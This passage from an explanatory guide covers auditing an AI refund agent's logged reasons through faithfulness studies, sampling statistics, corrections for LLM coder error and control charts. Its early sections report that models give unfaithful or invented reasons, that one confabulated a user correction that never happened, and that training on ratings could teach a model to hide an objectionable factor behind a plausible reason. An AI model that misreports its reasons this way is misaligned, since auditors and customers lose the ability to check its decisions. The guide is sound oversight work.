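Cue tests focus on influences that shouldn't affect a model's decisions, and models are trained on plenty of text in which people don't admit to such influences. The observer test covers all the differences between ordinary cases, and most of these are legitimate evidence that an explanation has no reason to omit. We would expect both kinds of result from a model that usually reports the main evidence but often omits a smaller influence that decides close cases.

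Shanklin and colleagues offer a more general way to describe the disagreement. They argue that the definition of faithfulness leaves open which cases to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favor and how to combine the results into one score. They apply this analysis to explanations that highlight or score parts of the input, not to free text, but the tests here differ in the same choices. An auditor who wants to know why most refusals happen can reasonably average over ordinary cases. If a customer alleges discrimination, an average is the wrong summary, because a small number of serious omissions would barely affect it. A paired test of the customer's apparent group would be a better check.

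Mayne and colleagues examined which features were behind the most misleading explanations when models predicted income. Changes to education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes to sex, race and age did not. This complicates the idea that models mainly hide embarrassing reasons. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant evidence. An auditor should therefore also expect mistakes in reasons about relevant evidence such as receipts and dates.

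### How a reason comes to be written

A language model produces its verdict and its reason by the same process, one piece of text after another. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no separate access to the computations behind the verdict when it writes the reason. If the verdict comes first, the model is continuing a text that already contains "refuse", and a reason for refusing continues that text well, whatever caused the refusal. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which suggests that this argument is slightly too strong, but the argument fits the rest of their result well.

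Even a reason written before the decision doesn't always influence it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and let it reason step by step. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so the reasoning was presumably of little use there.

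Many refund decisions are probably more like the science questions than the algebra, because an agent doesn't need a paragraph of reasoning to see that a request arrived on day 45 of a 30-day window. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning the model didn't need may still describe the decision correctly. Even so, the model would have made the same decision if it had written something else.

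They also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. This seems to contradict Kalyvas and colleagues, but the two studies measured different abilities. A larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so cutting that reasoning short affects its answers less. It can also be better at finding an edit that would change its answer. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models, so an operator can't assume that a bigger model will give better explanations.

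More recent experiments confirm that a reasoning trace can affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models normally included an expected item in over 99% of their answers. After the researchers inserted hints into the traces, the two Qwen models included the item less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 included it about 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the kind of hint.

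A trace can influence the answer and still give a false account of what led to it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small model for a haiku about a quark while planting the concept of an antibiotic in the model. When they warned it about the true topic, it wrote in its trace that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", which the user had not done. An auditor could catch this invention, though not an omission, by comparing the trace with the user's message, which is another reason to keep the input in the decision record.

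### Reasons that contradict the decision

Sometimes a model's stated reason doesn't support its decision. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) simulated groups of security monitors, all running Llama 3.1 8B, that had to escalate or dismiss alerts. When the agents could read one another's reasons, 27.2% of 92,874 decisions contradicted the reason the model had written with them. The software discarded these reasons. It then had the model write a new reason to fit the action (11.0% of all decisions) or left the reason empty (16.2%).

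The rate is this high partly because of how the simulation worked. The software estimated the model's probability of choosing each action and used those probabilities to draw one at random, but the model wrote a reason for the answer it had generated itself. If the model was slightly more likely to dismiss an alert, it could give a reason for dismissing it even though the software drew "escalate". In runs where the agents couldn't see one another's reasons, only 3.3% of decisions contradicted the reason, so the higher figure shouldn't serve as an estimate for other systems.

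Most decision agents act on the verdict they write, so they should contradict themselves less often. The same problem can still arise when something overrides the verdict after the model has written its reason. Suppose the shop's software turns every approval above a certain amount into a refusal and asks the model for a matching explanation. The log would contain a fluent reason for a decision the model never made. The decision record should mark regenerated reasons and keep the originals, because a mismatch between the two shows the auditor that something other than the model made the final decision.

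Blank reasons are easier to notice, but they can distort the mix of reasons an auditor sees. If agents mostly leave the field blank in close cases, an auditor who drops blank entries will mainly count easy cases. Magistrali and Shani note that the model and the draw are especially likely to disagree when the two actions are about equally probable, so the cases with missing reasons in their data probably aren't a random sample.

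### Asking for a reason can change the decision

Adding a reason field to an agent may also change whom the agent refuses. Karvonen and Marks found that a sentence or two of reasoning removed a racial gap in one of their settings, but a larger comparison showed no such benefit overall.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. These details suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. Eighteen models gave the résumés a verdict or score, both with and without first writing two or three sentences of explanation.

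In one setting, the models chose between a variant and the original résumé, which had no such details. In the other, they scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked which groups reached the top score for each job. The table shows averages over the 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. "Disparity" is the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups. "Deviation" is how far the result is from what it would be if the added details made no difference.

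| | Verdict or score only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two résumés: disparity | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Choosing between two résumés: deviation | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring separately: disparity | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Scoring separately: deviation | 0.702 | 0.759 |

All four averages got slightly worse when the models explained their decisions. But some models improved and others got worse, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that explanations make hiring decisions less fair in general. Still, an operator can't count on explanations to remove bias and should test their effect on the model it uses.

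The large deviations for separate scoring look worse than they are. A fair model would give all 41 versions of a résumé the same score, so a difference of one point out of 100 could keep a candidate from the top.

The refund shop should treat adding or rewording the reason field as a new version of the prompt. If the shop starts asking for reasons in April, an auditor can't assume that April's reasons explain March's refusals, because being asked for a reason may change how the agent decides. A paired test should include the request for a reason if the live agent has to give one.

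### When training rewards good-looking reasons

Developers often train language models on ratings of their answers. A rater can see the stated reason but not the process behind the decision. If raters mark down reasons that mention a customer's earlier complaints, the model can earn a better rating either by no longer considering the complaints or by still considering them and writing about the receipt instead. This training can therefore remove an objectionable factor from the stated reason without removing it from the decision.

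The auditor would then lose information. References to complaints would disappear from the log and "missing receipt" would become more common, while the refusal rate stayed at 20%. Someone who read only the reasons might conclude that the agent had improved.

Lanham and colleagues raised a version of this concern in 2023, suggesting that training on human preferences might push a model to disguise reasoning that raters would dislike, perhaps by encoding it in its choice of words. To test for such a code, they had another model paraphrase the reasoning and found that performance stayed about the same. This is evidence against a hidden code in that one model, but it doesn't rule out omission, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

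Training doesn't necessarily make stated reasons less faithful. Mayne and colleagues found signs that faithfulness may increase during the later stages of training, based on successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. They suggest rewarding explanations for how well they help an observer predict the model's behavior. This would reward informative explanations over merely polished ones, but a reward based on average performance across cases could still miss rare influences. The researchers also leave open whether results from ordinary tasks apply when a model has an incentive to misreport.

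A shop that rents its model can't control how the provider trained it, but it can avoid adding to the pressure to give convincing reasons. If staff rate the refund agent's reasons and someone uses those ratings to tune the prompt or choose between models, the ratings should at least depend on checking the reasons against the file. Otherwise the shop will select for reasons its staff find convincing, whether or not they match the file.

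### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of stated reasons can reply that human explanations have the same faults. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behavior. In one, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but denied that its position had affected their choice. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* also notes that people may leave out crucial causes or give explanations meant to convince others.

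Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior using shared ideas about what usually causes such behavior, so an outsider would guess much the same reasons. The observer test gave a similar result for language models. Another model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would replace the refund agent with clerks because clerks can explain themselves, but it is a weaker reason to trust the agent's log. Organizations that take fair treatment seriously compare decisions across customers and have someone other than the clerk review a sample, rather than relying only on what clerks say about their own motives.

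An auditor can test an agent by having it decide the same request a hundred times under different names, with no memory of the earlier attempts. This wouldn't work on a clerk, who would soon notice. Such tests are also more necessary for an agent, because a single model handles all 10,000 of the shop's monthly requests. If an account note influences that model without appearing in its reasons, it can affect every customer who has one, whereas a team of clerks would probably not all react to the note in the same way.

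## How reliable are samples and coded reasons?

The refund agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, and checking a stated reason against the file takes a few minutes, so the auditor will probably read some of the refusals and have an LLM coder sort the rest with a codebook. The rates in the audit then depend on which refusals the auditor reads and how often the coder is wrong.

### Choosing which refusals to read

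In a random sample, every refusal has the same chance of selection. If a program draws 200 refusals from the month's list, the share that are wrong is a fair estimate of the share for the whole month. But few of the 200 would come from small categories. For example, only about 20 would have the code "other".

A stratified sample avoids this. The auditor divides the refusals into groups, for example by the four reason codes, and draws a random sample from each.

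In a targeted sample, the auditor picks cases that look informative. Dubois and colleagues' suggestions include cases that barely passed or failed, runs that hit tool errors, and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. In the refund log, these might be requests that arrived one day after the 30-day window closed, or refusals that followed a failed upload.

Targeting is often the quickest way to find a problem, but it can't show how common the problem is. Suppose the auditor reads 40 refusals that drew angry replies from customers and finds that 24 were wrong. The agent clearly makes such mistakes, and the 24 cases may show how. But the auditor can't conclude that 60% of all refusals are wrong, because customers with good claims are more likely to be angry, and nobody knows how much more likely. The 400 appealed refusals have the same limitation, since customers chose which refusals to appeal.

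Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis that make up 5% of a log. If the auditor knows the size of each category and samples randomly within it, weighting can correct the overall rates for the oversampling.

### Weighting a stratified sample

Suppose the auditor reads 50 refusals under each code and decides whether the agent should have paid. A refusal for suspected abuse counts as wrong if nothing in the file supports the suspicion.

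| Reason code | Share of refusals | Wrong, of 50 read | Rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing receipt | 45% | 15 | 30% | 13.5% |
| Outside the 30-day window | 30% | 2 | 4% | 1.2% |
| Suspected abuse | 15% | 10 | 20% | 3.0% |
| Other | 10% | 5 | 10% | 1.0% |
| All refusals | 100% | 32 of 200 | | 18.7% |

The plain average of the four rates is 16%, but it treats each code as a quarter of all refusals. Missing receipts make up 45% and have the highest error rate, so the plain average is too low. The correct estimate weights each code's rate $\hat p_h$ by its share of refusals $W_h$:

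$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

This gives 18.7%, or about 374 wrong refusals a month. The estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of refusals read under each code. Here that is 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way.

A simple random sample of 200 would have had a slightly smaller margin of error, about 5.4 points. Reading 50 refusals under every code improves the estimates for the small codes but makes the estimate of the overall rate somewhat less precise. More than four-fifths of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missing-receipt refusals, so the auditor should read more of those next.

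### Putting an interval around a rate

Suppose the auditor now draws 200 missing-receipt refusals at random and finds that in 60 of them the customer had attached a receipt as a PDF. The rate is 30%, but another 200 refusals would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula works reasonably well even for small samples:

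$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.30$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 24% to 37%, so roughly 215 to 330 of the 900 missing-receipt refusals in a month would have had a PDF receipt attached. Even the low end justifies finding out what happens to PDFs. Halving the width of the interval would require reading about four times as many refusals, which is nearly all of the month's 900.

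The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for a reader who mistakes a delivery note for a receipt.

### When the sample contains no cases

An auditor might also look for something serious, such as the agent consulting the wrong customer's order, and find no case in 300 randomly chosen refusals. This doesn't show that it never happens. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of drawing $n$ refusals without a single case is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

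$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. Finding no case in 300 is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 20 refusals a month. The auditor must also have drawn the cases from the whole period, because 300 refusals from one day can't rule out a fault that occurred on other days.

The rule also holds only if readers catch every case. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for misses when they planned a search for faults in tests of AI agents. They calculated that ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more would take about 75 clean transcripts if people read them and caught 80% of faults, or about 120 if an LLM coder read them and caught 50%. Both figures match the rule of three with the rate multiplied by the share of faults caught,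 since 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) is 75 and 3 / (0.05 × 0.5) is 120. A perfect reader would need only 60. If the shop's readers catch 80% of cases, their 300 clean refusals are compatible with a rate of up to 1.25%, or 25 refusals a month.

### Correcting for coder error

An LLM coder can review far more refusals than a person can, but it misses some true cases and flags some it shouldn't. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged.

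Suppose the shop has an LLM coder check 4,000 missing-receipt refusals, about four and a half months' worth, for a valid receipt among the attachments. A simple program could count the PDFs, but it couldn't tell a receipt from a delivery note. The coder flags 1,440 refusals, or 36%. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true picture is this:

| | Receipt attached | No receipt attached | Total |
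|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,170 | 270 | 1,440 |
| Not flagged | 130 | 2,430 | 2,560 |
| Total | 1,300 | 2,700 | 4,000 |

The true rate is 1,300 in 4,000, or 32.5%. The flagged share is too high because the 270 false flags outnumber the 130 misses.

The auditor sees only the row totals but can work back from them. The flagged share $q$ combines correct flags from the true cases, whose share is $p$, with false flags from the rest:

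$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

With the shop's figures, the formula gives (0.36 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.325. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' work.

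The correction adds uncertainty because the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the coder's flags with human labels. If both estimates are 0.9 and come from 100 refusals with a receipt and 100 without, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 27% to 38%. That is only slightly narrower than the interval from reading 200 refusals without an LLM coder. Nearly all of the width comes from the 200 labels, so coding another 40,000 refusals would barely narrow it. Errors in the estimated specificity matter most here, so the auditor would do better to label about twice as many refusals without a receipt as with one.

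The human labels go further in another method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The auditor labels a random sample by hand and adjusts its rate according to how the LLM coder's flags in that sample differ from its flags in the full log:

$$\hat p = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{log}} - \hat q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the rate in the human labels, the two $\hat q$ terms are the shares of the sample and the log that the coder flags, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the auditor finds a receipt in 31% of the sample, while the coder flags 34% of the sample and 36% of the log. The coder flags less of the sample than of the log, so the sample probably contained slightly too few true cases. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the estimate rises to 32.5%. With 200 random labels and a coder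 as accurate as the shop's, the margin of error would be about 4 points, compared with 6.5 from the labels alone.

Both methods depend on a reasonably good coder. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, the denominator shrinks as the coder gets worse. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of one point in the flagged share would move the estimate by five points. The formula can also give impossible results. If the shop's coder flagged only 8% of refusals, less than its false flags alone should produce, the estimate would be −2.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in such cases.

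That study also shows how to include uncertainty about a classifier's accuracy in the final interval. An LLM classifier judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labeled set, it had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly redrew the papers and both accuracy figures 10,000 times, corrected the rate each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They acknowledge that this works only if the classifier was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

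In the refund log, the coder might misread more attachments in one language than in another. A single correction for all customers could then create an apparent gap between two groups that the agent had treated the same.

### How researchers check LLM coders

The simplest check is to read the cases that the coder flagged. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search logs of AI agents for several kinds of behavior, then checked some of the flags by hand. People agreed with 87% of 49 flags for violated instructions on a web research test and 94% of 36 such flags on an airline customer service test. On a third test, they agreed with all 31 flags for agents that had checked their own work.

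These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how much GPT-5 missed. Kapoor and colleagues chose precision because the logs were long and complex, which made misses much harder to check. Even for the perfect score, with no errors in 31 flags, the true error rate could be as high as about 10% by the rule of three.

On the web research test, GPT-5 flagged violated instructions in 67% of failed runs. If 87% of those flags were right, at least 58% of failed runs contained a violation. The share would be as high as 91% if every unflagged run also contained one, and precision alone can't rule that out.

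An auditor has to read unflagged cases to narrow that range. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) did this for an LLM coder that searched AI agents' posts for personal information about their owners. People checked 600 flagged posts and 361 unflagged ones, and found 6 real disclosures among the unflagged posts. The study reports this as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. The share of all disclosures that the coder missed could be much higher. In the shop's table, 5% of the unflagged refusals had a receipt attached, while the coder had missed 10% of all the receipts.

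A coder can also fail because its codebook has no category for what it finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, a language model that scored the agent wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it marked down brand voice in 113 of the 114 cases. The automatic check didn't use these scores.

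No formula can correct a rate when the check flags nothing and catches none of the known defects, because the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The study is small, and its authors work for the company that built the agent, but it is still a good reason to read some of the explanations a coder writes beside its labels.

Other LLM coders flag too much. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a language model searched real programming sessions for episodes in which an agent had let a developer down. It sometimes flagged behavior as bad when the developer had not complained about it. It also attributed failures to the agent when the log lacked the files needed to judge. A second pass by a language model kept only 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes, or 53.9%. If the second pass was right, a count based on the first would have been almost twice the correct number.

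Giving the coder more evidence seems to help. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 research projects carried out by AI agents. A judge given only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while one that could also open the code, data and reports found 80.7%, with higher precision. The second judge also had a detailed rubric and an automatic quality check, so the improvement may not come entirely from the files. For the refund agent, an LLM coder should at least see the attachments, because it can't tell from a stated reason of "missing receipt" that the customer attached one.

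Some researchers check a model's coding by having it label the same material several times and comparing the answers. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of 580 steps in an AI agent's research project five times. All five labels matched for 82% of the steps. Disagreement helps identify unclear cases, but a model can make the same mistake five times, and Pilditch and colleagues say that measuring error rates requires independent human labels or another outside standard. They are also cautious about rare labels. The model labeled only 2 steps as forming hypotheses, but it could assign just one main activity to each step and may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work.

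### Planted faults and rare errors

When real faults are rare, a hand-labeled sample may contain too few of them to measure sensitivity. Dubois and colleagues suggest making synthetic cases. Mohl and colleagues did so while developing their LLM coders, because ordinary transcripts contained few clear faults, but they left the synthetic cases out of the final test. The labels in that test weren't blind, because the people who made them could see the coders' output. Mohl and colleagues report that people would have struggled to find some of the faults without that help, so blind labeling might have missed them.

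In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM-based auditor they had built for agents that construct machine learning models. They planted faults in 75 of 125 decisions, such as letting information from the test data leak into training. The auditor caught 68 of the 75 faulty decisions and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 clean ones, giving a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 90% and a precision of 93%.

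The precision is that high because 60% of the decisions were faulty. Suppose an equally accurate LLM coder reviewed the refund agent's 10,000 monthly decisions, and 1% of them were faulty. It would catch about 91 of the 100 faults and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 sound decisions, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong. Catching every fault would only lower that to about 91%.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it was estimated from 50 clean decisions. Its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, and even at the low end, more than four-fifths of the flags would be wrong. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The seven planted faults that the auditor missed were borderline cases without an obvious warning sign, and natural faults might more often be like those.

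The correction formula is of little use at such low fault rates. The coder would flag 10.8% of the decisions, and with a specificity of 90% the corrected fault rate would be 1%. If the specificity were 91%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and at 89% it would be negative. Fifty clean decisions are far too few to distinguish between these specificities.

The shop could still use the flags to choose which cases to read. Staff would read the 1,081 flagged cases instead of all 10,000 and find 91 faults. To look for faults the coder missed, they could check a random sample of 300 of the 8,919 unflagged decisions. They would probably find none, but that result would still be consistent with up to about 89 missed faults, nearly as many as the coder caught.

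## Can reasons reveal anomalies that outcomes miss?

Some faults are hard to notice in a single record but form a pattern across hundreds, and that pattern may not show up in the approval rate. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe a hypothetical agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. Anyone who tracked only the approval rate would miss the change, and an applicant who learned what the agent now looks for might be able to exploit it.

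### Mismatches between reasons and outcomes

An auditor can look for several kinds of mismatch. Each has innocent explanations as well as worrying ones.

| Pattern | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady refusal rate, changed reason mix | The agent has stopped recognizing some valid evidence | Customers have changed, or the agent now checks the rules in a different order |
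| Steady reason mix, more reversals on appeal | The agent gives its usual reasons in cases where they don't hold | The appeals desk has become more lenient, or customers send better evidence when they appeal |
| Reason contradicts the file | The agent misread the file or opened the wrong one | The customer added a document after the decision |
| Missing reasons, or one stock sentence in many records | Logging has failed, or the agent fills in the field without examining the case | The cases really are alike, or the operator's template supplies the sentence |
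| Like cases decided differently | Something the agent doesn't mention affects its decisions | The rule changed in between, or the auditor overlooked a relevant difference |

An auditor needs only one case, and no calculation, to establish that a logged reason contradicts the case file. If the agent wrote "no attachment" but the file holds one that arrived before the decision, something went wrong. The agent may not be to blame, since other software can override a verdict and request a reason that fits the new verdict.

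When reversals rise, the auditor can put a few old files back into the appeals queue unannounced. If the desk now reverses refusals it upheld six months ago, the desk has probably changed rather than the agent. When two similar cases get different decisions, the auditor can submit each request several more times. If the answers vary, chance may explain the difference, though the inconsistency is still a problem for the customer who lost.

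Stock sentences are harder to interpret. If all 300 refusals for suspected abuse contain the same sentence, the auditor learns nothing from reading them beyond what the code already shows. A sudden increase in identical sentences is more useful, because the auditor can check what else changed at that time.

### A control chart of the refusal rate

A control chart plots a rate over time, with a center line at its usual level and limits showing how far chance would normally move it. Walter Shewhart invented these charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process (common-cause variation) from variation that comes from outside the process (special-cause variation).

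Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013) explain in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* that special-cause variation calls for a search for its cause, but under common-cause variation, only a change to the process itself will improve the results. If the refund agent's refusal rate always varies between 19.5% and 20.5%, the shop would waste its time looking for the cause of one month's 20.5%.

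For a usual rate $\bar p$ and $n$ cases per period, the conventional limits are three standard errors either side of the center line:

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

With a refusal rate of 20% and 10,000 requests, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the limits are 18.8% and 21.2%. In its second month, the refund agent again refuses 2,000 of 10,000 requests. The point falls on the center line, so nothing on the chart would prompt an investigation.

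### Testing the reason mix

The reason codes look very different in the second month. A chi-square test compares the counts with what the shop would expect if both months had the same mix:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O$ is an observed count and $E$ is the expected one. Both months had 2,000 refusals, so the expected count for each code is the average of its two counts.

| Reason code | First month | Second month | Expected in each | Contribution to $\chi^2$ |
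|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing receipt | 900 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 72.7 |
| Outside the 30-day window | 600 | 300 | 450 | 100.0 |
| Suspected abuse | 300 | 250 | 275 | 4.5 |
| Other | 200 | 150 | 175 | 7.1 |
| All refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 184 |

With four codes and two months, the test has three degrees of freedom. If the mix hadn't changed, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 184. A control chart for each code would also have detected the change. Missing-receipt refusals rose from 9% to 13% of all requests, which is outside that chart's limits of about 8.1% and 9.9%.

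Neither method shows the cause, so the auditor reads a sample of missing-receipt refusals from each month and finds that more customers now send their receipts as PDFs. The agent doesn't count a PDF as a receipt. Appeals might have exposed the problem eventually, but the reason codes were available as soon as the agent made its decisions.

These methods detect only changes. If the agent had ignored PDFs since its launch and customers had sent the same number each month, both months would have looked alike. The auditor would have found the fault only by reading the files.

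### When the wording changes and the decisions don't

Someone who prefers outcome statistics can reply that the mix of logged reasons may shift without any change in who gets a refund. The refund agent logs one code per refusal, even when a request breaks two rules. Suppose that in the second month, 400 customers who were late or otherwise ineligible also sent PDF receipts, and the agent logged "missing receipt" because it checks for a receipt first. The codes would change as they did in the table, but the agent would have refused all 400 anyway.

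Alternatively, the agent may have refused 400 customers with valid claims in a month that happened to bring 400 fewer refusals of other kinds. The refusal rate and the mix of reasons are the same in both situations, so the auditor has to check how many of the requests refused for a missing receipt also broke another rule. The large fall in the "outside the 30-day window" code is a good reason to start with late requests.

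A new model or prompt can also change the codes by describing the same facts differently. To test for this, the auditor can run stored requests through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case. If the decisions match but the codes differ, only the wording has changed, though that can still mislead customers about what to fix.

### Why the tests raise false alarms

Control limits narrow as the number of cases grows. If the shop handled a million requests a month, the limits would be 19.88% and 20.12%, and an ordinary holiday season could push the rate outside them. Mohammed and colleagues warn that with very large samples, most points may fall outside the limits, which could lead people to take the wrong action. The traditional chart allows for chance within each period but not for ordinary differences between periods.

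David Laney, one of their co-authors, developed a correction for this. As *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out, it multiplies the distance to each limit by

$$\sigma_z = \frac{\bar R}{1.128}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average change from one period to the next, measured in standard errors. Chance alone would produce an average change of 1.128 standard errors, or about 0.45 points for the refund agent. If the shop's refusal rate usually moves by 0.9 points a month, $\sigma_z$ is about 2, and the limits widen to 17.6% and 22.4%. The price is that a real jump to 22% would no longer trigger an alarm.

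This kind of extra variation is common. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care from 2013 to 2023, found it in every year for the full patient population and widened its outer limits to account for it.

The chi-square test is also sensitive to volume. Suppose missing receipts rose only from 45% to 48% of refusals, with the other codes shrinking in proportion. The statistic would be 3.6 at 2,000 refusals a month, below the threshold of 7.8, but 36 at 20,000. An auditor should therefore report the size of the shift as well as the test result. In the refund example, 20% of refusals would have to change code to turn one month's mix into the other's, a shift worth investigating at any volume.

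Both methods also assume that cases are independent, but one reseller might send 100 late requests in a day, or an outage might cause a whole afternoon's uploads to fail. If the shop's refusals came in groups of five with the same cause, the test should count each group once, and the statistic would fall from 184 to about 37. The second month's change would still be significant, but a statistic of 20 would fall to 4 and no longer count as evidence of a change.

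Watching many charts adds to the problem. A stable process produces a point outside three-sigma limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 points, according to *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks*. A single monthly chart would therefore give a false alarm about once every 31 years. If the shop divided its four codes by ten languages and five types of product, it would have 200 charts and, assuming they were independent, a 42% chance each month of at least one false alarm.

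Applying more rules to each chart, such as an alarm for a long run of points above the center line, also makes false alarms more likely. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control-chart rules, advises choosing them deliberately and preferably before collecting any data. An auditor who tries one rule after another on the same log will probably get an alarm even if there is no real anomaly.

### Small and gradual changes

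A chart with wide limits can take years to detect a small change. If the refund agent's refusal rate rose to 20.4% and stayed there, a monthly chart with the original limits would take about 44 months on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small differences. The auditor could keep a running total of each month's excess over 20.2%, never letting it fall below zero, and investigate when it passes 2 percentage points. This method would detect the same rise in about ten months on average.

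CUSUM charts can also adjust for case difficulty. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* does this for hospitals, using simulation to set limits that give a chosen probability of false alarms. A similar chart for the shop would allow for more refusals in a month with more late requests. But a lack of alarms doesn't necessarily mean good performance. In the study, one hospital with adverse events in 29% of cases triggered an alarm, while a larger one with adverse events in a third of cases didn't, partly because its greater volume gave it wider limits.

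The auditor also has to choose a baseline to compare each month with. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested two options in a simulation where five GPT-4o-mini agents answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. A chart with a moving baseline, based on the previous 200 steps, avoided most of these false alarms.

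The researchers then had one agent start giving the others a useless stock reply. The moving chart detected the switch when it took 10 steps. When it took 800, the chart's limits drifted along with the agents' answers and it mostly missed the change, even though the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues suspect that any monitor faces this trade-off, but their proof covers only moving baselines.

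Their charts tracked answers rather than reasons, but the problem is similar for a mix of reasons. If customers had switched to PDFs over two years, comparing each month with the one before might never have raised an alarm. The shop could also compare each month with a fixed one whose files someone has read carefully. It would get more false alarms but would be more likely to notice slow changes.

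### Comparing the text itself

Reason codes can't show a change within a category. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a test that compares the text of an agent's reasoning directly. Software turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For a high-risk agent, the operator averages the vectors of at least 500 approved examples to get a baseline $\mathbf g$, then averages the latest 100 in production to get $\mathbf p$. The drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

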